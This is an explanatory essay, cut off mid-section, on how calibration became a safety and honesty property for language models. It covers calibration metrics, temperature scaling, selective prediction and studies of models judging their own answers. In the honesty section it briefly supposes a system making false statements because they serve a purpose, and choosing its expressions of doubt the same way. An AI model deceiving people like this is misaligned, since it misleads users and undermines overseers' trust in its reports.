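# How calibration as a safety property carried over into language model research

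## What calibration means and why it was counted as safety

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. The idea is old in statistics and weather forecasting. In the 2010s, researchers working on image and speech classifiers (programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels) began to count it as a safety property. If a classifier's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, a person can step in before the mistake does harm.

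By 2020 other researchers were applying the same idea to language models, which write text instead of picking a label as a classifier does. Whether the safety argument still works for language models depends on the assumptions it was originally based on.

### Scoring confidence

*Confidence* means the probability, however obtained, that a model attaches to its answer being correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

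$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check calibration exactly, because hardly any two answers have the same confidence. Researchers instead use summary scores, mainly three, all of which can be computed from a made-up set of ten answers. Models A and B below give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and differ only in their confidence.

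| Answer | Outcome | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 7 | right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.7 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into confidence bins. Each bin counts in proportion to the number of answers in it:

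$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. Model A has four answers at 0.9 confidence, all right (a gap of 0.10), four at 0.8 with three right (a gap of 0.05), and two at 0.6 with neither right (a gap of 0.60). Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.18. All of Model B's answers are in one bin at 0.7, and 70% of them are right, so its ECE is zero.

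The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If all of Model A's answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.80 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE falls to 0.10. It falls because the underconfidence at high confidence cancels some of the overconfidence at low confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count this among the main weaknesses of ECE and add that authors rarely justify their choice of bins.

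The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer at 0.6 adds 0.36. Model A's ten terms sum to 1.52, for a score of 0.152, while Model B scores 0.21. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can get a perfect ECE by reporting its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer.

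The last of the three scores, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures *discrimination*, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. For Model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 18 pairs and ties in 3, which gives 19.5/21, or 0.93. For Model B, all 21 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

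| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.18 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model A with corrected confidences | 0 | 0.075 | 0.93 |

So Model B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the three mistakes. Checking Model A's least confident answers would immediately catch two of them, even though Model A is miscalibrated.

The Brier score reflects both properties, and Ovadia and colleagues cite the standard way of splitting it into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). Resolution rewards sorting answers into groups with different success rates, and reliability penalizes miscalibration. Model A scores 0.21 − 0.135 + 0.077, and Model B scores 0.21 − 0 + 0. In the table's last row, each of Model A's confidences is replaced with the actual success rate of its bin (1.0, 0.75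 and 0), which removes the penalty without changing the ranking. In practice, ten answers would be far too few for this adjustment. Because uncertainty depends on accuracy, a more capable model can improve its Brier score without being better calibrated, which complicates using the score as a measure of safety.

All three scores need only a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most current benchmarks already supply both. They checked the technical reports and model cards of nine language model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

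### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network's answer is the label with the highest probability, and researchers usually take that probability as the network's confidence.

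Work from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held for the much deeper networks of 2017. One comparison used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, an older five-layer design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A newer 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%. On most of the image and text datasets they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

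"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reported that calibration got worse when networks were made deeper or wider, when a technique called batch normalization was added, and when weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small) was reduced. The paper did not claim to have shown causation, but it offered a mechanism. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can only lower its training loss further by raising its confidence in those answers. In one run, the network's probabilities got worse on test images while its error rate improved from 29% to 27%.

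Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides all the logits by one constant T before the softmax. If three labels have logits 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives the top label a probability of 84%. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top probability drops to 63%. The labels stay in the same order, so the answer and the accuracy do not change. The probabilities approach equality as T grows very large, and the top one approaches certainty as T nears zero. The developer freezes the network and chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second. On the 110-layer network, this cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a whole matrix of adjustments, overfitted the held-out examples and raised ECE to 25.49%.

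Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox, and describe the method as still the most popular way to recalibrate a classifier. They prove that it is the only adjustment linear in the logits that never changes the predicted label. They also warn that if the held-out set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which drives confidence to 100%.

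Temperature scaling changes the size of the confidences but barely improves discrimination. If the ten questions in the table had two options each, Model B's ten equal confidences would stay equal at any temperature. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that an attempt of this kind failed because rescaling cannot add a signal that the original scores lack.

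The 2017 result on overconfidence described the networks of its day. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that several of the newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the ones Guo's group had studied. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that recent image models were underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016.

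A harder problem is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Guo and colleagues assumed there was none. Ovadia and colleagues tested for its effects by corrupting test images with blur, noise and similar distortions at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave low ECE on clean or lightly distorted images and much higher ECE as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated as distortion grew. They also gave non-digit images to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still produced high confidence. Hekler and colleagues later found cases where temperature scaling made calibration worse. For a model called EVA under the heaviest corruption, it left ECE 0.034 higher than no correction did. This matters a good deal for safety because unfamiliar inputs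 are where safety researchers most wanted a warning.

### Answering only above a threshold

A confidence score can act as a safeguard when it determines whether a model answers. The simplest rule is *selective prediction*, also called the reject option, in which the classifier answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise outputs "don't know". *Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.8, Model A answers eight of its ten questions and gets one wrong, so the risk is 12.5% at 80% coverage. At 0.9 it answers four and gets none wrong. Model B can't lower its risk by answering only some of its questions, because any threshold up to 0.7 accepts all ten answers, with their 30% error rate, and any higher threshold rejects them all.

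*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, traces research on this method to papers from 1970 and describes its typical use as passing hard or unusual cases to a human expert. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks and added a guarantee. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and an algorithm uses a labelled sample to search for the confidence threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping a statistical upper bound on the true error below that rate. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, their network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to answer every time. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the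 time, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the labelled sample.

Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that their method needs confidence only to *rank* answers correctly, so a badly calibrated model with good discrimination will do. Calibration matters when the threshold has to follow from costs. If a doctor's review of a scan costs 1 unit and an uncaught error costs 10, the machine's verdict is worth accepting when its chance of error is below one in ten, which means a confidence above 0.9. This rule is reliable only to the extent that the model's stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right. Calibration also matters when there is no labelled sample from the place where the system will work, because nobody can then tune a threshold by trial.

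### The safety argument

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) treated the reject option, in which a classifier declines to answer and hands the case to a human operator, as a form of "safe fail". Engineers use that term for devices that keep a system safe when it fails at its task, such as an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. Classifiers usually report low confidence near the boundary between two labels, which makes sense where training examples are plentiful. Varshney warned that where there are few or none, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary, and so is the distance of a new case from it. For rare combinations of features, Varshney advised ignoring the confidence and always having a person look at the case.

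The version that AI safety researchers took up came the same year. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody designed in. The last was distribution shift, which some of them had seen in speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. They wanted a model that often performs well in unfamiliar conditions and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a human for input.

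Their examples show why the second demand is about safety. A classifier might make a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for inspection. An autonomous agent might overload a power grid because it is wrongly sure that a region is short of power. The error itself may be unavoidable, but confidence makes it more dangerous by preventing the check that would have caught it, so the failure goes unnoticed. As a test project, they proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence would stay well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions were poor.

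Amodei and colleagues also saw gaps in the plan to ask a human. It may be unclear what to ask if the output is complex, and there may not be time to ask. They thought little work had been done on how a system should respond once it detects unfamiliar input.

Five years later, the emphasis had moved from machines that ask for help to people who oversee them. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed calibration under "monitoring", because human monitors need to know when to trust a system and when to override it. Otherwise, they wrote, people may defer to models too much and give up too much control. A model should convey its "domain of competence", the set of inputs it can handle, and it can do this with calibrated probabilities. If a model is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which it gives a 70% chance of rain. Like Amodei's group, they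 thought calibration was harder on data unlike the training data.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, extended the case to catastrophic risk by analogy with a chemical plant, where operators may learn to ignore uncalibrated dials and then miss real warnings. They make a fairly modest claim, treating calibration as one contributing factor in the safety of a whole organisation. In their rough ranking of research areas, "interpretable uncertainty" gets only one dot for neglectedness and two for importance, where adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and transparency get three.

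All four papers argue from examples and analogies, and none tests whether people who see calibrated confidence prevent more accidents than people who do not. It is easy to accept that calibrated confidence would help a doctor who is checking doubtful scans, and the papers were written with roughly that case in mind.

### What the argument relies on

A calibrated classifier makes a system safer when five conditions hold. The papers state some of them, and others are implicit in the setting.

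1. Each answer has one well-defined confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picked. Each test input also has a correct label, so there is no doubt about what the confidence refers to.

2. The number comes from the prediction itself and is not a separate report. The probabilities that determine the label also supply the confidence. The classifier does not first answer and then describe how sure it is.

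3. Errors come from ignorance or unfamiliar input. The noisy recordings of Amodei and colleagues and the thinly covered regions in Varshney are both of this type. The classifier returns the label it scores highest, and it is wrong because its training did not prepare it for the case.

4. Later training does not push on the number. Guo and colleagues fit the temperature last, with the network frozen. Nothing that happens afterwards rewards the model for sounding more or less sure.

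5. Someone reads the number and acts well on it. The doctor or driver has to see the warning in time, understand it, and do better than the machine on the cases it hands over. Geifman and El-Yaniv nodded to this when they pictured a self-driving system alerting a driver who is "hopefully not sleeping".

### How a language model is made

Developers typically trained a classifier of this period on labelled examples and then, perhaps, adjusted its temperature. A language model goes through more stages. In the first, pretraining, developers start with a network with random parameters and adjust it to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in very large collections of text from the tokens before it. The result is usually called a *base model*, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Mattei and Loureiro observe that a base model is still a classifier in form, whose labels are the tokens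 of its vocabulary and whose softmax gives each one a probability. It is not yet an assistant, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a base model treating an instruction as text to continue.

The next stage, instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on examples of instructions with good responses. *Preference fine-tuning* then trains the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that predicts which response people would choose. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, and that companies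 repeat the cycle many times. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Many recent models also undergo reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, where the reward comes from checking the answer instead of human comparisons. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this method alongside the preference methods.

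## How the idea passed from classifiers to language models

Calibration entered language model research mainly through work on question answering. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups built systems that could decline a question or signal doubt, using scores and corrections that Guo and others had developed for classifiers. From 2021, AI safety researchers also studied calibration and treated it as part of honesty.

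### Questions with no answer in the text

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) required a model to pick out the words in a paragraph that answered a question. Every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could do well by choosing whichever phrase looked most related. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble the answerable ones and made sure that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

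The models in this study learned to predict the probability that a question had no answer, and abstained when that probability passed a threshold. The best one scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that gives full marks for abstaining correctly. People scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When models answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers were the planted ones.

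The study's stated aim was better language understanding, and despite its title, it did not measure calibration. "Not knowing" also had a narrow meaning, since a person who already knew the name of the treaty would still have had to abstain.

### Confidence in pre-trained classifiers

Desai and Durrett (2020) brought calibration itself into language model research with *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two networks that developers first train on large amounts of text and then fine-tune to choose among labels. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and which of four endings best continues a story.

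On data like the fine-tuning data, both models had an ECE between 1.8% and 2.7%, and temperature scaling brought it to about 1%. On sentence pairs from other kinds of writing, RoBERTa's ECE was 3.6%, compared with 12.8% for an older network without pre-training. On pairs of Twitter posts, however, RoBERTa's ECE was slightly higher than the older network's (9.6% compared with 8.4%).

The right correction also depended on data that a developer might not have. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on the story endings and 3.61 on a harder set built to fool such models. Another remedy, label smoothing, which trains a model to give the wrong labels a little probability, cut RoBERTa's ECE on the harder set from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on the original set from 1.8% to 8.8%. Ovadia and colleagues had found a similar problem with distorted images.

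Desai and Durrett wrote that a calibrated model signals that it "knows what it doesn't know". The phrase fits their experiments well enough, because the models they tested were still classifiers.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar questions

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) studied the case closest to the one that had worried safety researchers. Kamath, Jia and Liang trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on questions drawn half from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as trivia questions paired with snippets from the web. The system had to answer as many questions as it could while getting 80% of its answers right.

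A threshold on the model's own probability worked poorly because the model's accuracy at a given confidence differed between the two halves. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on the others. Kamath's group therefore trained a small second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right. The calibrator used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from a third collection, chosen to represent the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee.

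The calibrator raised the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. Perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones would have raised it to 75%. Declining all unfamiliar questions would have been too cautious, since the model still got 40% to 50% of the questions right in most of the other collections.

In the same study, Kamath and colleagues tested whether this skill carried over to the 2018 task of spotting questions with no answer in the text. It barely did, with the calibrator scoring 54.0 and the plain probability 53.1, against 48.9 for always abstaining. Training on unanswerable questions did not help the model predict its own mistakes either. The researchers concluded that the two tasks are very different. A model trained only on answerable questions gets every unanswerable SQuAD question wrong, but these questions look just like the training questions,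 so a method that detects unusual input has no basis for flagging them.

In their error analysis, 62% of a sample of 100 confident "errors" were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans of text that should have counted as correct. This problem is rare with image labels but becomes more common as answers get longer and more open-ended.

### The probability of a written answer

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, treated the model as a writer of text. A language model gives an answer Y to a question X a probability by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

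$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

Jiang's group calculated a model's confidence in its top answer to a question by dividing that answer's probability by the total probability of all the candidate answers. They tested the models T5, BART and GPT-2. When they asked whether the probabilities were well calibrated, their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". For example, when asked what process has oxygen and sugar as its products, a T5 model gave respiration a confidence of 1.00 and photosynthesis, the correct answer, 0.00.

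UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many sets of questions, had an expected calibration error of 9.5% on multiple-choice questions and 22.2% on a harder mixture of subjects. The best combination of remedies included further fine-tuning, temperature scaling, paraphrased answers and extra text from Wikipedia. It reduced the calibration error on the multiple-choice questions from 9.5% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 75%.

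Larger models were better calibrated. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an ECE of 6.7%, compared with 9.5% for the 3-billion version. Guo's group had seen the opposite when they enlarged image networks. Jiang and colleagues suggested that language models train on so much text that the amount of data no longer limits them, whereas it did limit image networks trained on a small set of photographs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

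Unlike a classifier choosing from a fixed list of labels, a language model can word the same answer in many ways, and its probability is spread across them. In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.04 to "devoted", the correct description of a character, and 0.94 to the synonym "dedicated". Jiang's group added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each answer, which they made by translating it into German and back. This helped somewhat on multiple-choice questions. They left out questions with free-form answers, the kind of output that most distinguishes a language model from a classifier, because they found it hard to judge which answers were correct.

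### Matching a chatbot's wording to its chance of being right

Also in 2020, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues examined whether the confidence a chatbot expressed in words was calibrated, in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk, and had people label each reply for correctness and for how sure it sounded, from admitting ignorance to answering without any hedging.

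The chatbot BlenderBot got 4.8% of the test questions right but answered more than a quarter of them confidently. Of those confident answers, 13.7% were correct. The researchers then trained a calibrator to predict from the chatbot's internal state whether an answer was right, and fine-tuned the chatbot so that a control signal could make it sound sure or unsure without changing the answer. If the predicted chance of being right was below 0.375, the signal was set to make the chatbot express doubt. The original BlenderBot had asserted that a garron (a type of pony) was a lizard, while the fine-tuned version wrote, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

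Confident answers were now correct 38.9% of the time, and the improvement came almost entirely from asserting less. On 3,793 test questions, the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, and the number of those that were correct fell from about 145 to 28. The chatbot now hedged most of its correct answers, and most of its remaining confident answers were still wrong. A better match between wording and accuracy is worth fairly little to someone using a system this weak, and Mielke and colleagues warned that it was no reason to deploy such models more widely.

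The calibrator had an ECE of 1.8%, but a constant prediction of about 5% would also have scored well because the chatbot was nearly always wrong. It is also unclear how much the calibrator used the chatbot's knowledge, since a model can often predict which questions are harder without it. A version given only the chatbot's encoding of the question did almost as well, and so did a separate BERT model with no access to BlenderBot's internals.

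This study changed the setting more than the earlier ones had. Confidence had been the number that produced the answer, but here a second system estimated it and a third step put it into words for whoever was chatting with the bot. The justification changed too. Mielke's group extended the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should try to say what is true to include "being truthful about what one knows".

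### From reliability to honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made the fuller case for calibration as a standard for speakers. It focuses on systems that converse with millions of people and explicitly sets aside narrower ones such as image classifiers. The paper calls an AI system *truthful* if it avoids stating falsehoods, and *honest* if it states only what it believes. Under its wider ideal of broad truthfulness, systems should also be "well-calibrated, self-aware, and open about the limits of their knowledge."

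Evans and colleagues wanted rules against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. No system can know everything, so such rules would be unfair if complying required perfect knowledge. They argued that a system needs only to be calibrated, meaning aware of what it does and does not know. When uncertain, it can decline to answer or state its doubt, which makes any error less severe. They saw that this could lead to caveats around every sentence, but expected users to find that irritating and developers to respond.

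Two months later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic included calibration in their definition of alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They called an assistant aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". To be honest, an assistant had to give accurate information and be calibrated. For example, it should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It also had to be honest about its own level of knowledge, and imitating the manner of a humble expert was not enough.

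They gave two reasons for treating honesty separately from helpfulness and harmlessness. Honesty could in principle follow from the other two, since people value it, but they thought it distinct and important enough to deserve separate attention. They also thought it more objective, so some training for it, including calibration on factual claims, might not need human judges. The paper measured the calibration of its preference models, which score answers, but not of what the assistant told people. All but the smallest of these models were very well calibrated on summaries like those they had trained on.

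Askell and colleagues discuss the older idea of a system that fails safely in the same paper, under a separate heading on "secure" AI. They write that developers may want systems that fail "both securely and loudly" in case alignment is incomplete, and they cite the 2021 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which had listed calibration as a tool for human monitors. In Anthropic's scheme, calibration is instead part of the assistant's character, and loud failure, which calibration was once meant to provide, is a separate desired property.

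Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also co-wrote Askell's paper and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's study of whether models can judge their own answers. The 2022 paper opens with the goal of training honest AI systems and uses "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes calibration and self-knowledge. Its review of earlier work cites Guo, Ovadia and Minderer on classifiers, as well as Desai and Durrett, and Jiang's group. It names the BlenderBot study as perhaps the most similar to its own, but does not mention *Concrete Problems*.

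Another link is *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), a paper from OpenAI and Oxford that describes training a model to state its confidence. It cites Askell's paper and thanks Dan Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, who was another author of *Concrete Problems*. These links show that the researchers knew both literatures, took the measurements from one, and mostly wrote new reasons for wanting them. They don't show that anyone deliberately carried over the 2016 argument.

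The new label also brought in the model's beliefs. Honesty, as Evans's group defines it, compares statements with beliefs, while calibration compares confidence with outcomes. A model that faithfully reports a confidence far above its accuracy is honest but badly calibrated. BlenderBot with an outside calibrator could be well calibrated without reporting any belief of its own. Evans and colleagues were wary of honesty as a standard because a system rewarded in training for both honesty and some useful falsehood may come to believe the falsehood. It would then count as honest, though a check against the facts would catch the error.

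### Does "unfamiliar input" still mean anything?

By 2023 the phrase "know what you don't know" covered several different abilities. The text lacked the answer in the 2018 task, whereas in Kamath's it contained the answer but the model was likely to miss it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) used 1,032 questions that three annotators all judged to be unanswerable, so no amount of training would enable a model to answer them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) examines whether what a model says about its knowledge matches its behaviour. In one of its examples, a model correctly names lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but says it doesn't know when the question begins with "Do you know the answer?" A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others, as Kamath's group found for the two they compared.

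The 2016 worry about inputs unlike the training data did not exactly match any of these. Such inputs are easy to define when a developer can identify the training set. Kamath's group could do so for the question-answering part of BERT's training, and treated each of the other five collections as a new domain. When a model is trained on much of the web, hardly anyone can tell which questions resemble something in the data.

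One possible substitute is to measure how improbable the input is according to the model. Jiang and colleagues gave a correction method this measure of the question's text, as a sign that the question might come from outside the training distribution, along with the lengths of the question and answer and a measure of the model's uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions, the method did slightly worse than temperature scaling, which uses none of that information. They did not test improbability on its own, so the result is only weak evidence against using it.

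Familiarity can also cause errors. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3, even when prompted to be accurate, repeats common misconceptions, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. That claim presumably appears many times in the model's training data, so a detector of strange inputs would flag nothing, and the model's confidence might well be high.

The term "out of distribution" still has two narrower uses. One covers facts that are rare in the training text or later than it, which a model is likely to get wrong even when the question is in ordinary English. In this sense, missing facts replaced unfamiliar inputs as the main worry. The other use applies to the part of a system that estimates confidence. When Kadavath and colleagues call arithmetic and code "out of distribution", they mean that their confidence estimator had trained only on trivia questions,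 regardless of what the language model had read. Such estimates transferred only partly to new tasks, so distribution shift remains a problem for the confidence estimator even where it is hard to define for the language model itself.

### From an operator's signal to a speaker's duty

In the classifier argument, low-confidence cases went to a person who could take over. This handoff was already missing from the question-answering studies. Kamath's system abstains to avoid showing users a wrong answer, but no one takes over the question. In the honesty papers, the warning usually goes to the person who asked, who may be the least able to supply a better answer.

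An operator who watches one system all day can learn how often it is right when it reports 70% confidence, while a user who sees a single hedged reply has little to compare it with. Jiang's group suggested that future work study how calibration affects users. Mielke's annotators judged how sure the replies sounded, but the study did not test whether readers were misled less often.

The honesty framing has two advantages. It gives a reason to want calibration when there is no operator, as is usually the case for someone using a chatbot. It also covers false statements that a system makes because they serve some purpose, a danger that Evans's group took more seriously than innocent mistakes. Calibration helps less against such statements, because a system that selects its statements for effect could select its expressions of doubt in the same way.

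Both framings still appear in current guidance. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, and uses in training them, Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence as part of honesty. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

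A ranking like this does not determine when a model should decline to answer, because that also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 9.

Policy writers still use the older vocabulary. In a 2024 brief in the series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes uncertainty quantification as training systems that "know what they don't know".

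## Asking a model to judge its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues studied whether a language model can estimate the chance that its own answer is right. Unlike a classifier, the model first writes an answer and then makes a separate prediction about it. That prediction can be badly off even when the answer is good.

The group used four of Anthropic's models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. Nearly all the experiments were on base models. (A brief one on RLHF models found poor calibration, which a temperature adjustment largely repaired.)

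### Lettered options

Jiang's group had found that a language model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer. Kadavath's group avoided this by labeling the possible answers (A), (B), (C) and so on, and having the model reply with a letter. Each reply is then a single token, and the prompt includes all the options before the model chooses. The model then works much like a classifier with a fixed list of labels.

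The largest models were well calibrated in this format on BIG Bench, a big collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size, and again when the prompt included five solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable link across the BIG Bench tasks.

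When the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. Calibration on that option also became much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. To use "none of the above" properly, a model has to judge whether any of the concrete options is good enough, rather than just pick the best one, and that is closer to what a safety warning requires.

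The researchers then asked for this judgment directly, by showing the model a question with one proposed answer and having it say whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. Half of the proposed answers were correct and half were wrong options from the original question. The largest model was well calibrated here except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Calibration at those extremes matters for safety because a rule such as "skip the human check above 95%" depends on it.

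### P(True): judging an answer already given

The same format works for answers that the model wrote itself. The researchers sampled an answer from the model, put it back into the prompt as the proposed answer, and read off the probability the model assigned to "(A) True", which they called P(True). They tried the method on trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), school math problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

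A model's own answers were harder for it to judge than options written by people, because its own answers are the ones it finds plausible. In a cross-check between models of different sizes, answers from small models were the easiest for every model to judge. A capable model's errors are therefore the hardest to catch this way, although larger models were also better judges. A base model also has no explicit way to tell whether it or someone else wrote the text in its prompt.

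With a fixed prompt containing six handwritten examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated. Nearly all arithmetic answers, right or wrong, scored above 50%. When the prompt instead contained 20 graded examples from the same task, calibration became reasonably good, but separation improved much less. The examples therefore had an effect similar to temperature scaling, and both methods require answers from the task that have already been graded.

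Showing the model several of its own answers also helped. In the paper's example, the model has to judge whether James Monroe is the correct answer to the question of who was the third president of the United States. The prompt first lists five samples: Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. The list gives the model alternatives to compare with Monroe and shows that Jefferson came up more often. This probably makes the task more like multiple choice, which these models were already good at. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for programs and worked mathematics solutions.

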